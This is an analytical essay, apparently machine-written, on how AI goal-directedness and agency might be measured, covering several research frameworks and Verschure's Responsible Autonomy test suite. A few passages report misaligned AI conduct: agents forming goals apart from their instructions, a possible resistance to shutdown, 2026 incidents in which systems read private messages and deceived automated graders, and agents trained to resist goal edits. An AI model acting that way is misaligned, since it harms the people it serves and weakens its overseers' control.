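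To break the new tie, the judge can put the lamp at the left end and leave the charger at the right. If the machine can find the charger without the lamp, three moves to the right would favour charger-seeking by 729 to 1, and three to the left would favour the reflex by the same odds. If it knows the charger only by its light, a charger-seeking machine would also go to the lamp, because it would mistake the lamp for the charger. She should then let the machine reach the lamp several times and find no power there. A charger-seeker that can learn should stop going to the lamp, while a machine driven by the reflex should keep returning to it.

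### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two whole families of hypotheses in this way. A device description gives a direct rule from a system's inputs to its outputs, and an agent description gives the goal the system pursues. Every system allows both kinds of description, so the question is which predicts better. Let *M*g be the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and *M*d the probability that the device descriptions give to it. If both families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

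P(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table that determines the triangle's next move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. The table has 24 entries, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. An agent description names one balloon as the goal and predicts that the triangle will take a shortest route to it. Both kinds of description allow for mistakes. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

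| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

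The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple rule is unlikely to lead there, and the longer path provides more moves to use as evidence. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it pursues its goal clumsily.

The two other kinds of path are less informative than the odds suggest. The only goals in Orseau and colleagues' agent descriptions were the four balloons, so the calculation did not test whether the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, a description they admit is tempting. For the random path, the formula allowed only two answers, agent or device. A description that gave each direction a probability of one quarter would have predicted the path about 20 times better than the device descriptions did.

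Another path shows how much the result can depend on the hypotheses. The triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favor of the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues then repeated the calculation for the same moves but allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, as people do, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of the agent descriptions.

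The result also depends on how much computing power the observer has, which is partly why Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective. An observer with unlimited power can turn any agent description into a device description by including a program that works out what a pursuer of the goal would do, which adds only a limited amount to the description. If long computations count against a description, device descriptions may score so badly that everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing agent descriptions to compensate, but the tester has to decide by how much. The manager and the engineer who disagreed about the booking agent could therefore expect the same answer from this formula only if they first agreed on how to weigh the computation each explanation requires.

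### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug designed for the purpose, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock as an example against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does.

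Their simplest example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

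Trying to go left gives the mouse only a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. The chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice should try to go left. The test is whether π(*p* = 0.75) ≠ π(*p* = 0.25), where π is the mouse's policy. The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials, because otherwise its failure to adapt would show only that it didn't know the ice had changed.

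A further experiment tests whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice if it wanted to be in the right-hand square only for the cheese, but keep adjusting if it wanted to be there anyway. The judge in the corridor does something similar when she lets the machine discover that the lamp no longer leads to power.

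Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose the best policy for their circumstances, and the experimenter must be able to change how every variable responds to the others. They apply the procedure to models of systems, not running systems. One example is a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. In 2021, Tom Everitt, one of the team, and other co-authors had argued that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore what the system recommends. By their test, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed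 way.

A policy frozen after training generally fails the test, since it can't adapt to new effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues count such a policy as an agent only together with its training process, and a thermostat only together with its designers. The booking agent's weights are also frozen, but the office can tell it in words when the effects of its actions change. Suppose the office adds to its instructions that cancelling a booking now locks the room for the rest of the day. If the agent stops cancelling and looks for another way to get a room, it has adapted. If it cancels anyway, the judge has some reason to doubt that it was cancelling to get the room.

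*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency". It notes that AI researchers generally apply much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. A system described as having functional agency therefore may not meet List's conditions, let alone stricter ones.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can give two answers about the same mouse. It finds an agent only if the person who draws up the model has marked some variables as "mechanisms", which describe how other variables behave, and nothing in the definition settles which variables to mark. The procedure also answers only yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.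 It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with *n* options:

MEG = the average of [log P(action, if the system pursues the goal) − log(1/*n*)]

Assuming that a system pursues a goal leaves open how well it does so. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success, assume that behaviour at each level is otherwise as random as possible, and use the level that best predicts the system's behaviour. When there is a series of decisions, they add up the prediction scores.

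Suppose a mouse has two options and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it.

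The score depends on which variable the tester chooses as the possible goal. Suppose the machine in the corridor goes left 90% of the time, wherever its charger is, and the charger is at each end half the time. The machine scores 0.37 if the chosen goal is "being at the left end" and 0 if it is "being at the charger". If the charger were always at the left end, both scores would be 0.37 and the judge could not tell the two goals apart.

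MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where wind can push the system towards a cliff. When they made a policy act at random more often, its score fell towards zero, as it should, but the fall was steep. A perfect policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, while one that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's goal. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a goal, since the system may be pursuing the goal but making mistakes.

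In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and gave the system the best policy each time. Its score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 with three squares, and was 18.9 with four. An easier goal can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. They also searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed between 32 and 36. Because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, the best-fitting goal included only those squares. It was narrower than the goal the policy was built for, so a judge who relied on the search would have misidentified the true goal.

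The measure can also fail to distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system must score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If the corridor machine can fill its battery only by standing at the charger, "standing at the charger" will score at least as high as "having a full battery". To find out which of the two the machine pursues, someone would have to unplug the charger and see what the machine does, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend for the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the situations tested, and suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

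### Adaptation as a necessary condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distrust tests based on behaviour alone, because two systems can behave alike while working in quite different ways. They instead classify systems by how they process information:

- A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory.
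- A Class II system has internal states that record past inputs, but it always transforms its input by the same rule.
- A Class III system changes the rule itself in response to its own earlier outputs.

If *I* is the input, *R* the output, *T* the rule and *t* the time, a Class III system works like this, apart from some random noise:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ), and then *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

*G* is the procedure that updates the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that reaching Class III is necessary but not sufficient for genuine agency.

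They illustrated the classes with simulations of a simple thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and a modified memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When they fed each a regular wave, the switch's output followed the input at once. The ordinary memristor's output traced the same loop repeatedly, which shows memory. The modified memristor's loop drifted over time, which shows that the relation between input and output was changing. This puts it in Class III, although Kagan and colleagues state that it does no learning. Because a single electrical component can pass the test, a judge would learn much only from a failure.

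It is also doubtful that agency requires Class III. Suppose the corridor machine reads a map before each move and uses a fixed procedure to work out a route. The map shows where the charger is and what each motor command does. If someone swaps the motors and the map shows the change, the machine reverses its commands and still reaches the charger. It seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it adapts when its actions have different effects. But its procedure never changes, so it would be in Class II at most. A judge who requires Class III needs to explain why changing the procedure matters more than responding correctly to a change in the world.

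### Tests on language models

MEG would be uninformative if a tester applied it to the text a language model produces. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, if the tester allows sufficiently complicated goals. For the booking agent, a tester should choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether the manager has a room on Thursday. The score compares what the agent did with what it might have done, so the tester must also be able to run other policies in the same office, or a simulation of it, and can't rely on a log of past bookings.

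A low score can mean that a model doesn't pursue a goal or that it isn't able to reach it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate the two in language models. Everitt's team first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled conditions, then works out how well it could do on a larger task if it fully used them, and compares this with its actual performance. Suppose the booking agent finds a free slot in 90% of separate tests and writes a correct booking command in 90%. If the two skills are independent, it should complete the whole task about 81% of the time. If it completes the task only 54% of the time, it achieves two-thirds of what its skills allow.

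Such a shortfall could still have other causes. The agent may have both skills but lose track of the task when combining them, which would be another lack of ability, not a lack of interest in the room. The method therefore works only as well as the tester's list of relevant capabilities. It also measures pursuit of an assigned goal, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody suspected.

Some researchers search the written reasoning of language-model agents for goals the agents were not assigned, and have found agents forming goals that depart from their instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this method depends on the subjective judgement of the people who read the logs, and that it is unclear how often such behaviour would arise outside artificial scenarios. The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the agent.

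Another approach is to look for goals inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because networks can achieve the same goal in many different ways. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were very small and the program was given only their raw weights. Xu and Rivera, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, had looked at activations instead.

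### Dependence on the frame

All these methods require someone to choose the hypotheses, the variables and the boundary of the system before the calculation starts. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran's account of agency into four conditions: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to that goal. They argue that a judge can apply each condition only after making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

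They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, a judge could draw the booking agent's boundary around the language model alone or around the model with its tools and memory. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" selects actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each will bring. The design contains two agents with different goals when described in detail but only one when described more coarsely, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

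Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal, even a rock, whose goal could be to convince all observers that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that every behaviour is consistent with a goal that values all outcomes equally. They therefore need a criterion beyond the behaviour itself, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out trivial ones.

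Whether an agent counts as adaptive also depends on the frame. The booking agent's weights don't change, but the text it works from grows, and if the program stores an error message from Monday, that message can change what the agent does on Tuesday. If the text counts as input, the agent applies one fixed rule and belongs in Kagan and colleagues' Class II. If the stored text counts as part of the agent's rule, the agent changes that rule through its own outputs and reaches Class III.

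This makes Kagan and colleagues' brief reply to Abel and colleagues less convincing. They object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the argument is mistaken. Kagan and colleagues' own hierarchy also seems to need a choice of boundary before it can classify the booking agent.

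Rajcic and Søgaard draw the more radical conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the tester's model of it. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Another is that the usual models assume a single agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. When two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They suggest watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

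Their examples show that testers need to specify the goal carefully and that present methods don't scale well, but not that every specification is equally good. A tester can rule out many specifications by replacing the cheese, or feeding the mouse beforehand, and seeing whether the mouse still runs.

A measurement that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but once that reference is fixed, a speed reading can be checked. Similarly, once two judges agree on the boundary and the variables, they can check each other's calculations about the booking agent. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument, which they describe as philosophical and not yet a formal proof, shows only that some choice is necessary. They leave open which principles for choosing are defensible and mention predictive or explanatory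 power as one candidate. In the corridor, a frame that records the lamp and the charger separately is better than one that treats them as a single object, because it lets the judge discover something they would otherwise miss. A judge should therefore report the frame with the score and check whether the result holds under other reasonable frames.

### Whose goal, and whether the choice was free

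If a judge does all this and the booking agent scores close to the maximum for getting the room, she has good evidence that it pursues that outcome, but the score doesn't show whose goal it is. The agent would score the same whether it had in some sense adopted the manager's goal or only passed it along. When an experimenter steers Orseau and colleagues' triangle straight to a balloon, the calculation correctly detects pursuit of the balloon, but the goal is the experimenter's. Kenton and colleagues similarly observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

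A high score is also limited evidence of free will. On List's account, it is mainly evidence for the first condition, intentional agency, and even then it doesn't show whether the system has beliefs. Adapting when its actions have different effects, as Kenton and colleagues require, would be some evidence that the agent has causal control. But the score can't establish that the agent had alternatives, because the tester supplies the list of options. The calculation for the mouse, for example, assumes that it could have gone either way.

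People can also pursue a goal consistently without acting freely. Someone with a compulsion to wash her hands may go to the sink at every opportunity, find another when the nearest one is broken, and so score high for the goal of clean hands. People who act out of compulsion don't meet List's conditions, but a judge who looked only at the score could mistake a strong compulsion for free choice.

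## Intervening on the mechanism behind a decision

Someone can make the same trips to the sink out of compulsion or by free choice, so a judge has to find out how the behaviour comes about to tell which it is. With an AI system, she may be able to change part of the mechanism and see what happens to the decision.

### A filter or a weighing

The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that consistently follows a rule. The system may do so because a filter blocks certain outputs, or because it weighs the rule against competing priorities when it chooses an action. Its response can be the same in both cases.

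Suppose the office forbids its AI agents to cancel current employees' bookings, and tests two agents. The first agent's language model has never received the rule. It tries to cancel any booking that is in the way, and separate code blocks the command if the organiser is on the staff list. The second agent has no such code. Its instructions include the rule, and its model weighs the rule against the goal of getting a room. In 100 trial runs, neither agent cancels a current employee's booking.

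People can differ in the same way. One office assistant leaves a colleague's booking alone because the calendar program has greyed out the cancel button, and another leaves it alone because he thinks cancelling would be unfair. When the second AI agent keeps the rule, its own beliefs and aims may make the difference to what it does, as List's causal control requires. In the first AI agent, the code intervenes after the model has chosen to cancel. Someone who counts that code as part of the agent can say that the agent kept the rule, but would still have to show that checking a staff list amounts to a belief or an intention.

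The difference matters in practice to the office. If the filter checks only the cancel command, the first agent might move a colleague's meeting to Friday instead. The second agent is more likely to avoid this, because moving the meeting causes much the same trouble as cancelling it, but it might break the rule if the manager's meeting were important enough.

### Changing the process

A researcher who suspects that the second agent weighs the rule could test this in four steps:

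1. She locates the supposed process. She records the model's activations with the rule in its instructions and again without it, and takes the consistent difference as a candidate for how the model represents the rule.
2. She writes down her predictions. If the agent weighs the rule, weakening this representation should lead to more cancellations, especially when the meeting is urgent. If something else enforces the rule, cancellations should stay at zero.
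3. She halves the candidate representation and leaves the text and the random draws as they were. In a separate set of runs, she makes an equally large change in a random direction.
4. She compares the results with her predictions.

Suppose that after the targeted change the agent cancels colleagues' bookings in 12 of 100 runs with a routine meeting and 64 of 100 with an urgent one, while the random change produces one cancellation in each set. This would be good evidence that the agent had been weighing the rule against the urgency of the meeting. For the first agent, the researcher would switch off the filter instead. If that agent then cancelled bookings in nearly every run, whether or not the meeting was urgent, the filter had been preventing the cancellations.

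Such results can have other causes. The Brighter Side of News points out that in brain experiments, disrupting a mechanism can also affect learning and attention more broadly. An agent that could no longer read the organiser's name would cancel more bookings too, so the researcher should check that it still reads the calendar correctly. A change that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the model may hold the same information and take over. Very large changes can also put a model into states it would never reach by itself, so it is better to weaken the representation gradually and see whether the cancellations rise gradually too.

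### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic describe an experiment of this kind on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it wrote any of the second line.

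When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". This kind of replacement succeeded in 70% of the 25 poems they tried.

The experiment is most relevant to causal control. When the researchers removed "rabbit", the line changed, as List's first test requires. His second test requires that such a state usually have the same effect in similar circumstances. The 25 poems give some evidence of this, although the replacement failed in 30% of them.

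The experiment also provides modest support for List's other two conditions. A word that shapes the whole line leading up to it is at least a simple example of a desire in his sense. That the model considered "habit" as well as "rabbit" suggests it had more than one ending available. The switch to "habit" is better evidence of this than the switch to "green", because "habit" was the model's own second candidate, while the researchers supplied "green". But ending a line of verse is a small choice, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the model wanted to write a couplet in any sense that a critic of List would accept.

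### Six capacities

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist at Miguel Hernández University of Elche in Spain, has proposed a set of such interventions. He published two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in November 2026. The first, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026), treats free will as a set of abilities for controlling behaviour. He argues that these abilities evolved because animals had to deal with other creatures whose intentions they could not see. He calls the combination "Responsible Autonomy" and proposes that all six of its capacities are necessary.

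The second paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026), describes a model of how a brain could produce these capacities. In the model, the brain generates possible actions, develops them, selects one and carries it out if it passes certain checks. Verschure considers an act free to the degree that it results from this process in the agent itself. The process can be fully deterministic, so freedom in this sense does not require chance.

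Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates the capacities with the example of someone who finds a lost wallet while rushing to work. The table pairs that example with simplified versions of the tests in the second paper.

| Capacity | The person with the wallet | The test and the result that would support the capacity | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
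| Active decoupling | Imagines the absent owner worrying | Make the system's predictions fail. Its trust in its own model should fall before its behaviour changes | Trust that never changes, or changes only after the behaviour does |
| Endogenous drive | Wants to reach work on time | Remove an internal need but keep the rewards. The motivation should disappear with the need | Motivation that follows the reward, or a need that nothing satisfies |
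| Leeway | Could look for the owner, go to the police or post a notice | Vary how many options the system starts with and how widely it explores them. Leeway should rise with the first and be greatest at a middle value of the second | Only one option, or exploration that becomes disordered |
| Normative self-governance | Does not keep the contents, because they belong to someone else | Reduce the weight of social considerations to its minimum. Choices should change more than after a dummy intervention | Near-indifference to others, complete deference to them, or norms that only track punishment |
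| Diachronic integrity | Has always valued honesty and acts on it now | Disrupt the depth, narrowing or coherence of deliberation separately. Integrity should collapse and recover when that one factor is restored | A goal that dissolves before the system acts, or one that nothing can reopen |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as their own | Drive the action from outside. The system's estimate that it is the author should fall | Claiming an action that someone else drove, or disowning one's own |

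Verschure expresses each capacity mathematically. Leeway is the breadth of the options multiplied by how far the system explores them. Breadth is *H*/log *N*, where *H* is the entropy of the options (a measure of how evenly the system's attention is spread over them) and *N* is the number of options it can hold at once. A system that can hold four options has a breadth of 1 when it considers all four equally, 0.5 when it considers only two equally, and 0 when it considers only one. Unlike List's alternative possibilities, leeway depends on which options the system considers. If Luther never considered recanting, he still had that option on List's account, but it would add nothing to his leeway on Verschure's.

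Active decoupling depends on how much the system trusts its own model of the world. After each round, trust moves part of the way towards a target that reflects how well the model has just performed:

new trust = old trust + *w* × (target − old trust)

The factor *w* is larger when trust is falling than when it is rising. Suppose *w* is 0.5 for a fall and 0.1 for a rise, and the system acts on its deliberations only while its trust is at least 0.7. A bad failure that sets the target at 0.3 takes trust from 0.9 to 0.6, so simpler reactions take over. If the target then returns to 0.9, trust takes four good rounds to rise back above 0.7. A tester who can read the trust value can check whether it changes before the behaviour does, and whether it falls faster than it recovers.

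The formula for normative self-governance describes one way a system could weigh a rule. The system adds up its reasons for and against an action, giving a weight of β to social considerations and 1 − β to its own needs. It acts only if the difference between the two totals exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with the smaller total, because strong reasons on both sides mean more conflict.

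Suppose that, for an agent built this way, its own need for a room counts 0.8 in favour of cancelling a colleague's booking, and the colleague's interests count 0.9 against. With β = 0.6, the reasons for cancelling total 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and those against total 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the threshold is 0.1 plus half the smaller total, it is 0.26. The difference between the totals is only 0.22, so the agent keeps deliberating. If a tester lowers β to 0.2, the totals become 0.64 and 0.18, the difference rises to 0.46 and the threshold falls to 0.19, so the agent cancels. If an agent kept the rule only because of a filter, the same change would not make it cancel the booking.

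### The test suite and its verdicts

Verschure calls the tests the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA). A tester starts from the hypothesis that the system has neither autonomy nor responsibility, and needs evidence of each capacity to reject it. If the system behaves well but the predicted internal change does not occur, the tester counts the behaviour as mimicry.

Each capacity receives a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not identified". The last, which The Brighter Side of News calls "undetermined", applies when the tester cannot observe the relevant process closely enough to decide. A system needs all six capacities to qualify, and a high score on one does not make up for a low score on another. A capacity can also be excessive. A system that gives social considerations almost all the weight fails as a sycophant, while one that gives them almost none fails as a psychopath.

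Verschure keeps a separate set of tests for safety, such as whether people can stop the system and inspect its model of the world, because passing the main suite does not make a system safe. An agent with its own needs could treat being switched off as a threat to those needs and resist.

The proposal builds on a theory that Verschure has developed over three decades, and he counts more than 370 studies derived from it. Those studies support parts of the model, but they don't show that the new tests measure free will. Nobody has yet built the full architecture to his specification or run the whole suite of tests on a human or an artificial system.

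### The incidents of 2026

According to Science X, Verschure holds that no current AI system has achieved Responsible Autonomy. Nobody has run the full suite, so this is a prediction from his theory and a judgement about how current systems work. He did apply the framework to two security incidents from 2026 and concluded that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities.

Verschure lists the three as endogenous drive, normative self-governance and experiential ownership, and classes the other three as not identified. He says the harm depended on a live channel that the designers did not know was open, and that the deception was aimed at automated graders, not human overseers. The systems' tendency to behave this way also fell more than a hundredfold in the software setup intended for normal use. He concludes that the systems acted as proxies for humans and that the incidents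 were failures of development, deployment and governance.

These details support the claim that the developers made serious mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about agency. A human office assistant might also read colleagues' private messages if someone left the archive unlocked, and stop once it was locked. The lock's large effect on his behavior would not show that he had no will of his own.

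The three negative verdicts also don't clearly follow from the suite's own rules. Verschure says that these systems had no declared control variable that a tester could have changed, and under his rules an unreadable process should lead to "not identified". Comparing two software setups changes the system's surroundings, not an internal process. The negative verdicts seem to rely mainly on the argument that the systems' goals and norms came from people, which doesn't require an intervention.

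Another of Verschure's predictions adds to this doubt. He expects a typical AI system with built-in safeguards to score lowest on drive, leeway and ownership, and to be undetermined on self-governance, but he reverses the verdicts on leeway and self-governance for the incidents. The systems involved may have differed from his typical case, but two testers with only the incident reports could easily have disagreed about which capacities to mark as failed.

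### The starting assumption

A test can start by assuming that a system has no autonomy without deciding the answer in advance, because the assumption only determines who has to produce evidence. If weakening the booking agent's representation of a rule changes its decisions exactly as predicted, the result is equally informative whatever the tester assumed at the start.

The assumption matters more when evidence is weak. Suppose a test through the public interface detects a capacity in 40% of the systems that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If a system fails, someone who initially gave it a 50% chance of having the capacity should lower that only to about 39%, so the failure doesn't confirm that the capacity is absent. Verschure's third verdict guards against treating such a failure as confirmation, if testers use the verdict consistently. But three undetermined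 capacities and three doubtful failures don't support his statement that the incidents confirm the starting hypothesis.

Verschure's conditions influence the result more than his starting assumption does. He requires endogenous drive, which means that a system must have internal needs, such as the need for food or social contact, and act to reduce them. He says a system could run a maze flawlessly and still fail because it isn't acting on such a need, and he excludes systems that pursue only a supplied reward. An ordinary language model has nothing it must keep within bounds in this way, so it fails before anyone starts the experiment. The requirement resembles the enactivists' condition of self-maintenance. List has no such condition, so a judge who follows him can use the same method of intervention without it.

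Verschure considers the objection that his suite only measures whether a system conforms to his theory. He replies that the capacities come from recurring requirements in the philosophical debate, and that a system with a different design can pass if it has the internal process specified in that design. This allows for other architectures, but it doesn't establish that freedom requires needs, since List draws on the same debate without including them. The design of a language model also specifies very little about how the model decides. Nobody specified the representation of "rabbit", but the researchers found it and changed it. A fair test should accept processes that researchers discover as well as those that designers specify.

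### Whether humans would pass

Verschure predicts that a typical human would pass on all six capacities, but this too is an illustration of his theory, not a result. He expects addiction to push drive above its upper limit and psychopathy to put self-governance at its lowest point. If all six capacities must be supported, a person with an addiction would not qualify, although she might still choose her friends and work quite freely. Reporting the six results separately would be more informative, and Verschure's view that freedom is a matter of degree also suggests doing so. *Free Will and Neuroscience* likewise describes people as having free will to varying degrees, and includes cases in which control fails completely.

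Even healthy adults might fail parts of the test for ownership. In the choice blindness experiments, some people defended a photograph they had rejected, much as the model accepted "bread" as its own word. They seem to have claimed authorship too readily, which Verschure counts as a failure.

People might also fail a test that looked for a special signal of free choice in the brain. enikos.gr's *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* ("The mystery of free will...") describes a study in *Imaging Neuroscience* that compared free choices, such as picking a doughnut over a tart, with forced ones, such as taking a tart because only tarts are left. It found that the brain reaches both decisions in very similar ways, with activity building up to a certain level before the person acts. But people's preferences and experiences still shape what they choose. A tester would therefore learn more by changing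 what someone prefers and seeing whether their choice changes too than by looking for a process that occurs only in free choices.

Researchers can copy an AI system, change one copy and run both from the same starting point, but they can't do this to a person. Verschure himself says that researchers can access and perturb artificial systems to a degree that isn't possible with the brain, so if testers applied his rule strictly, many of their verdicts on humans would be "not identified".

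People don't withhold judgement about each other for that reason. A judge may still set a higher threshold for language models because they can imitate the outward signs of choice. But she should not require an AI system to have a perfectly stable goal or an accurate sense of authorship if most people would not meet that standard either.

### Goals that others can edit

One reason Science X gives for the negative verdict on current AI systems is that people supply their goals and norms, and designers or operators can modify or override those goals and norms. Where a goal comes from and whether people can change it are separate matters, because a goal supplied from outside can later be impossible to change, and a goal that nobody supplied can still be editable.

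Being able to edit a goal doesn't by itself show that the goal belongs to someone else. Doctors can use drugs or, as in Hawking's example, brain stimulation to change what a patient wants. Verschure lists points where drugs could alter the processes in his model, and suggests that the hormone oxytocin affects how much weight people give to social considerations. Nobody concludes that a patient's wishes were never her own because a doctor could have changed them.

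Buckareff's argument that direct manipulation can prevent behaviour from being an exercise of agency applies while someone is steering the system. If a researcher suppresses the representation of "rabbit" while the model writes, she is arguably partly responsible for the word "habit". That doesn't imply that she was responsible for "rabbit" in the run she left alone. If being editable were enough to make a goal someone else's, this kind of experiment could never test the system's own goals, because any goal a researcher could edit would not be the system's own.

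Verschure also separates these questions in his proposal for safe AI. He wants developers to build in a stop command and some norms that the system cannot unlearn or trade against its needs. He scores these outside the main suite, so an agent could in principle have all six capacities and still be subject to norms that its developer fixed. He also accepts that an indoctrinated agent could pass, because the suite tests whether a system has the capacities, not how it acquired them. Someone who thinks indoctrination makes a person's goals inauthentic will need a further condition about where goals come from, such as the one Formosa and colleagues propose.

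How a system responds to an edit can be more informative than the fact that it can be edited. Suppose an engineer changes the booking agent's goal from getting a room to keeping the rooms empty. One agent might simply pursue the new goal, while another might notice that the goal conflicts with its other commitments, ask the manager about it and go back to looking for rooms. The second agent has something like the stability that Verschure calls diachronic integrity, and its response would also be relevant to a critic who cares about the ability to decline a goal. But a developer could have trained it to resist such changes, so the question of origins would remain open.

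### Judging from outside

Most people can only send an AI system requests and read its replies. Verschure's suite has a mode for them, in which the tester changes the context instead of the mechanism. For example, the tester might create a conflict between the task and someone else's interests instead of changing how much weight the system gives those interests. Verschure expects this mode to produce less precise results and more verdicts of "not identified".

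An outside judge could test the two office agents by asking for a room for a routine meeting, then for a visit by an important client, then for a medical emergency. If an agent starts to break the rule or ask for an exception as the stakes rise, the simple hypothesis that a filter blocks every cancellation is wrong. She could also ask for a room that becomes free only if a colleague's meeting moves to Friday. An agent that never cancels meetings but readily moves them may have a filter that checks only the cancel command.

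These tests can rule out a particular filter, but they can't show that there is no filter. Some filters are language models that respond to context, so they might allow an exception in an emergency. An agent that weighs the rule might weigh it so heavily that no request changes the outcome. The company may also have added instructions that the judge cannot see, or replaced the model between her tests.

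A judge can learn much more from a little more access. In the office example, a log that includes blocked commands would reveal the filter without anyone looking inside the model, because it would show that the first agent kept trying to cancel colleagues' bookings and the second did not. The judge needs to read the model's activations to find a possible representation of the rule, and change them to test whether that representation affects the decision. When developers publish a model's weights, outsiders with enough computing power can do this. Their findings may suggest what to look for in a model whose weights are secret, but that model may work differently.

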